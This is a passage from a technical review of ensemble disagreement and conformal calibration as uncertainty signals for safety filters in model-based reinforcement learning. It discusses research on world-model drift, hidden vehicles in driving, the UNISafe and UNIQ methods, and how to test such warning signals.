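The recurrent world model had the fewest collisions in Wang's first experiment, but disagreement can fail in a different way in models of this type. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Biased Dreams* on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a cart-pole and making three different bodies run or hop. For each task they trained five world models from different seeds, and for each world model they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next compact state.

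Berger and colleagues also trained a decoder that converts compact states into body positions, so that they could measure errors in physical units. They ran the model for 50 steps without new images, replayed the same actions in the real simulator, and measured the distance between the predicted and true positions. For each trained model, they used ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement.

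From the familiar starting states, the position error grew over the 50 steps while disagreement stayed low. From the unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because Berger and colleagues chose the starting states for their extreme disagreement. The result from familiar states does not have this problem. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

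Compression may explain this. When a simulation reaches a situation absent from the recordings, the transition predictor may still output a compact state that resembles a recorded one, because it has learned to produce only such states. Its later inputs then look familiar, and all ensemble members have learned what usually follows, so they tend to agree. Unlike the glass wall failure, which came from the encoder, this failure can occur even if the encoder represents the first image correctly.

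Suppose the car's model simulates a drive into a new type of barrier and drifts back to the open floor instead:

| Simulated step | Disagreement | Error in the car's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 cm |
| 2 | 0.3 | 15 cm |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 cm |
| 10 | 0.1 | 120 cm |

If disagreement stays at 0.1 from the third step on, it adds up to 1.9 over ten steps. In an accurate simulation with a disagreement of 0.1 at every step, the total is 1.0. A penalty like ActSafe's, which sums disagreement over the steps, would therefore be less than twice as large for a path that ends more than a metre from the true position as for an accurate one.

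The simulations also overestimated reward, probably because the trained policy performed well in the familiar regions. The simulations might underestimate costs for the same reason if most familiar states are safe, but Berger and colleagues did not measure costs. They describe their evidence for the drift towards familiar states as qualitative, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the compact states. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem and that the world model has to change.

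Models that predict physical states directly seem less prone to this. Berger and colleagues plot one such ensemble that became visibly unstable after an unfamiliar start instead of settling into familiar motion. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement in these models is a good indicator of error away from the data, provided that the networks are large enough to represent the dynamics. Their algorithm stops a simulation when the uncertainty of one step, or the total along the path, exceeds a threshold. Using it, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional planning controller. This is evidence that the model was accurate where the algorithm used it, but it doesn't show that every warning was correct. Frauenknecht also worked on the paper by Berger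 and colleagues, so the finding about compressed models comes from researchers who otherwise rely on disagreement.

### Agreement about a hidden vehicle

Ensemble members cannot disagree about something that none of them predicts. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) describes this problem in simulated motorway driving. The agent received noisy positions and speeds for itself and the four nearest vehicles. In the hardest setting, each vehicle was missing from this data in half of all steps. During training, a teacher with complete information guided the agent, and disagreement among five networks determined the strength of that guidance. Disagreement was not used in a safety constraint.

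The five networks predicted the driver's next observation, in which a hidden vehicle appears as zeros. If a vehicle is hidden both now and at the next step, the networks receive zeros and have to predict zeros, which is easy to learn. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness". If a van hides a cyclist, for example, the networks can all agree on where the van will be and predict nothing behind it. Their disagreement is then close to zero, however dangerous overtaking would be.

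In the hardest setting, the guidance fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. A schedule that reduced the guidance at a steady rate, without an ensemble, did better, with an average return of 116.5 against 89.2 over three seeds. But the early fall is weak evidence that the ensemble was blind to the hidden vehicles, because the guidance fell even sooner, after about 1,500 steps, when only 10% of vehicles were hidden. The method had set its scale for high and low disagreement during the first 800 steps, when the networks had barely trained, so ordinary learning would have pushed later disagreement towards the bottom of that scale. This does not affect the argument about what the members predict.

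Haklidir proposed training the ensemble to predict the complete state, which a simulator can supply, but did not test this. This training would probably help while examples of hidden vehicles are scarce. With more data, the members could agree again. If a cyclist is behind the van on 5% of passes, all five members will eventually predict a probability of 5%, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric from the driver's point of view. A cost critic can account for this kind of risk even when the members agree. If each of those passes ends in a collision with a cost of 40, the critic learns an average cost of 2 per pass, provided the data contain enough such collisions.

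### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

A safety filter can check every simulated transition instead of judging a path by its later states. This is necessary because a world model can wrongly predict safe states after an unsafe action. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a certain danger zone. When the model simulated a drive into the zone, the car jumped to a safe position.

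Their filter, UNISafe, counts a transition as a failure if the ensemble's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. It also learns a value for how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible, and it takes control when this value is too low. The value depends on the worst moment of the simulated path, so one spike in uncertainty can mark the whole path as unsafe even if disagreement fades afterwards. UNISafe could catch the unfamiliar starts in Berger and colleagues' experiments, but not the errors that grew from familiar starts while disagreement stayed low.

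Seo and colleagues wanted a measure that does not react to ordinary randomness. The plain variance of the members' means can be high in a noisy system, partly because noisy training data scatter the fitted means. They instead use a difference of entropies, like the measure of Jain and Bates, in a version that has an exact formula for normal distributions. For two members whose means are Δ apart and whose noise has the same standard deviation σ, it gives

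u = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))) / 2].

When two predictions are 2 centimetres apart, u is 0.38 if the noise is 1 centimetre but only 0.03 if the noise is 4 centimetres.

In a simulated task, a robot arm with two cameras had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished in time |
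|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Both uncertainty measures prevented failures that the simpler filter missed. Plain variance prevented them about as well as u, which isolates epistemic uncertainty, but it often kept the robot from finishing. The main benefit of u was therefore fewer unnecessary interventions.

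The team also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where it had to remove blocks without toppling the tower. The training data contained 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When the team replayed the actions from 50 recorded collapses, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the filter that covers only known failures. Disagreement can thus be useful with camera images, despite the bias that Berger and colleagues found. Seo and colleagues do not guarantee that UNISafe prevents every failure, and they note that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

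In tests on a simulated car, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states at the chosen threshold but only 43% when the threshold was 0.3 higher.

### Setting the threshold from held-out data

Seo and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data to decide how large a margin should be. Suppose a designer sets aside nine episodes of the car's driving and subtracts the predicted cost of each from its actual cost. In order, the differences are

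−5, −3, −2, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 13.

To cover a new episode with at least 80% probability, the designer takes the eighth-smallest of the nine differences, since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. That difference is 6, and the designer adds it to every prediction, so a predicted cost of 18 gets an upper limit of 24. If the new episode is exchangeable with the other nine, its difference is at most 6 with at least 80% probability, by the same ranking argument as for the costs of ensemble members.

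The designer can also divide each difference by the ensemble's disagreement for that episode. If the eighth smallest ratio is 2.5, the margin is 2.5 times the disagreement, so the designer can use data to choose k for a confidence bound. With or without this division, the limit applies to the cost of a single episode. To limit expected cost, the designer would have to use policies as the calibration examples and average each policy's cost over many episodes.

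UNISafe applies the same idea to uncertainty instead of cost. For each held-out trajectory, Seo and colleagues find the uncertainty level that only a small share of its steps exceed. They then choose a threshold that is at least as high as this level for all but a small share of trajectories. With both shares set to 10%, at least 90% of new trajectories of the same kind will have at most 10% of their steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it does not limit how many dangerous transitions stay below the threshold, because the held-out data contain no examples of unfamiliar danger.

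*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration to put ensemble disagreement on a common scale across tasks. The method learns from recorded data to maximise reward, without a cost constraint. It holds out 20% of the data and measures how far each state's estimated value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the ensemble's disagreement at every state by the 90th percentile of these differences, and makes its value estimates more cautious where the result is high. If that percentile is 5, disagreements of 2 and 10 become 0.4 and 2. Dividing by a single number leaves the order of the states unchanged, so a state where all members make the same error still has low disagreement and looks safe. Upadhyay describes the step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state.

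UNIQ's average score on nine tasks was 85.2, against 81.6 for IQL, the established method it builds on. It is unclear how much the calibration contributed. On one task, UNIQ scored 59.3 with calibration and 16.1 without it, but the two versions also used different penalties on disagreement. With the same penalty, the calibrated version scored 13.7, slightly less than the uncalibrated one. These ablations used a single seed.

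Conformal calibration assumes that new errors are exchangeable with those in the calibration episodes, and a changing policy can break this assumption. Suppose the nine held-out episodes come from a car that drives at 1 metre per second. With the margin of 6, driving at 3 metres per second also appears to stay within budget, so the next policy update switches to that speed. The critic may underestimate costs by 20 at 3 metres per second, but none of the nine episodes contains such an error. Optimisation also tends to select policies whose costs the critic underestimates, so the new policy's error is not exchangeable with the old ones. Recalibrating with episodes from the new policy helps only until the next update, and those episodes may already exceed the budget. UNIQ recalibrates every 5,000 training steps, and Upadhyay notes that the coverage guarantee holds at the time of calibration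 but not throughout training.

Upadhyay suggests an online extension that adjusts the margin after every observation. For a target of 90%, it could raise the margin by 0.9 whenever the actual cost exceeds the upper limit and lower it by 0.1 otherwise, so ten misses in 100 episodes would leave the margin unchanged. This keeps the long-run share of misses close to 10% even if the policy changes. However, the margin grows only after an episode's cost has exceeded its limit, which may be too late for a real car.

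### How to test a warning signal

A designer can test a signal in a simulator before relying on it. For example, the designer could save 60 policies from different stages of training, record the ensemble's average cost estimate C̄ and disagreement S for each, and then measure each policy's true cost over many new episodes. If disagreement is informative, policies with a higher S should tend to have larger differences between the true cost and C̄. Wang recommends rejecting any signal whose correlation with the harmful outcome is below 0.3. For a signal that supplements a cost estimate, the correlation should be with the error in that estimate. Using the correlation with the harmful outcome itself would lead the designer to reject an ensemble whose members correctly agree that a familiar pillar is dangerous.

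An uncertainty signal can rank the policies perfectly by error and still be ten times too small, so correlation with the error is not a sufficient test. Conformal calibration can correct the scale. It is harder to fix a signal that has the right scale but does not rank the policies. For example, a constant margin of 10 might cover 90% of the errors without identifying which policies are uncertain.

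Coverage also has to hold near the budget, where a reward-seeking policy tends to end up. The 60 policies might give these results with a budget of 25:

| Upper estimate of cost | Policies | True cost within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 to 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 22 to 25 | 10 | 5 |

Overall, 54 of the 60 policies (90%) are within budget, but only half of the ten closest to the limit are. Ten policies are too few for a precise estimate. Even with 40, an estimate of a true share of 90% would have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

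The designer can remove one kind of situation from the training data, such as all drives faster than 2 metres per second, and then test the ensemble on those unfamiliar states. Disagreement should rise with the cost error and stay high for as long as the simulation is wrong, but it did not do so in the world models of Berger and colleagues. The removed situations should include hazards that the agent's sensors cannot detect.

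The designer should also train the agent again with a fixed margin of the same average size as the one based on disagreement. If the agent earns as much reward with as few violations, the ensemble's warnings added nothing beyond general caution. Haklidir's steady schedule provided such a comparison, and it beat the ensemble in the hardest setting.
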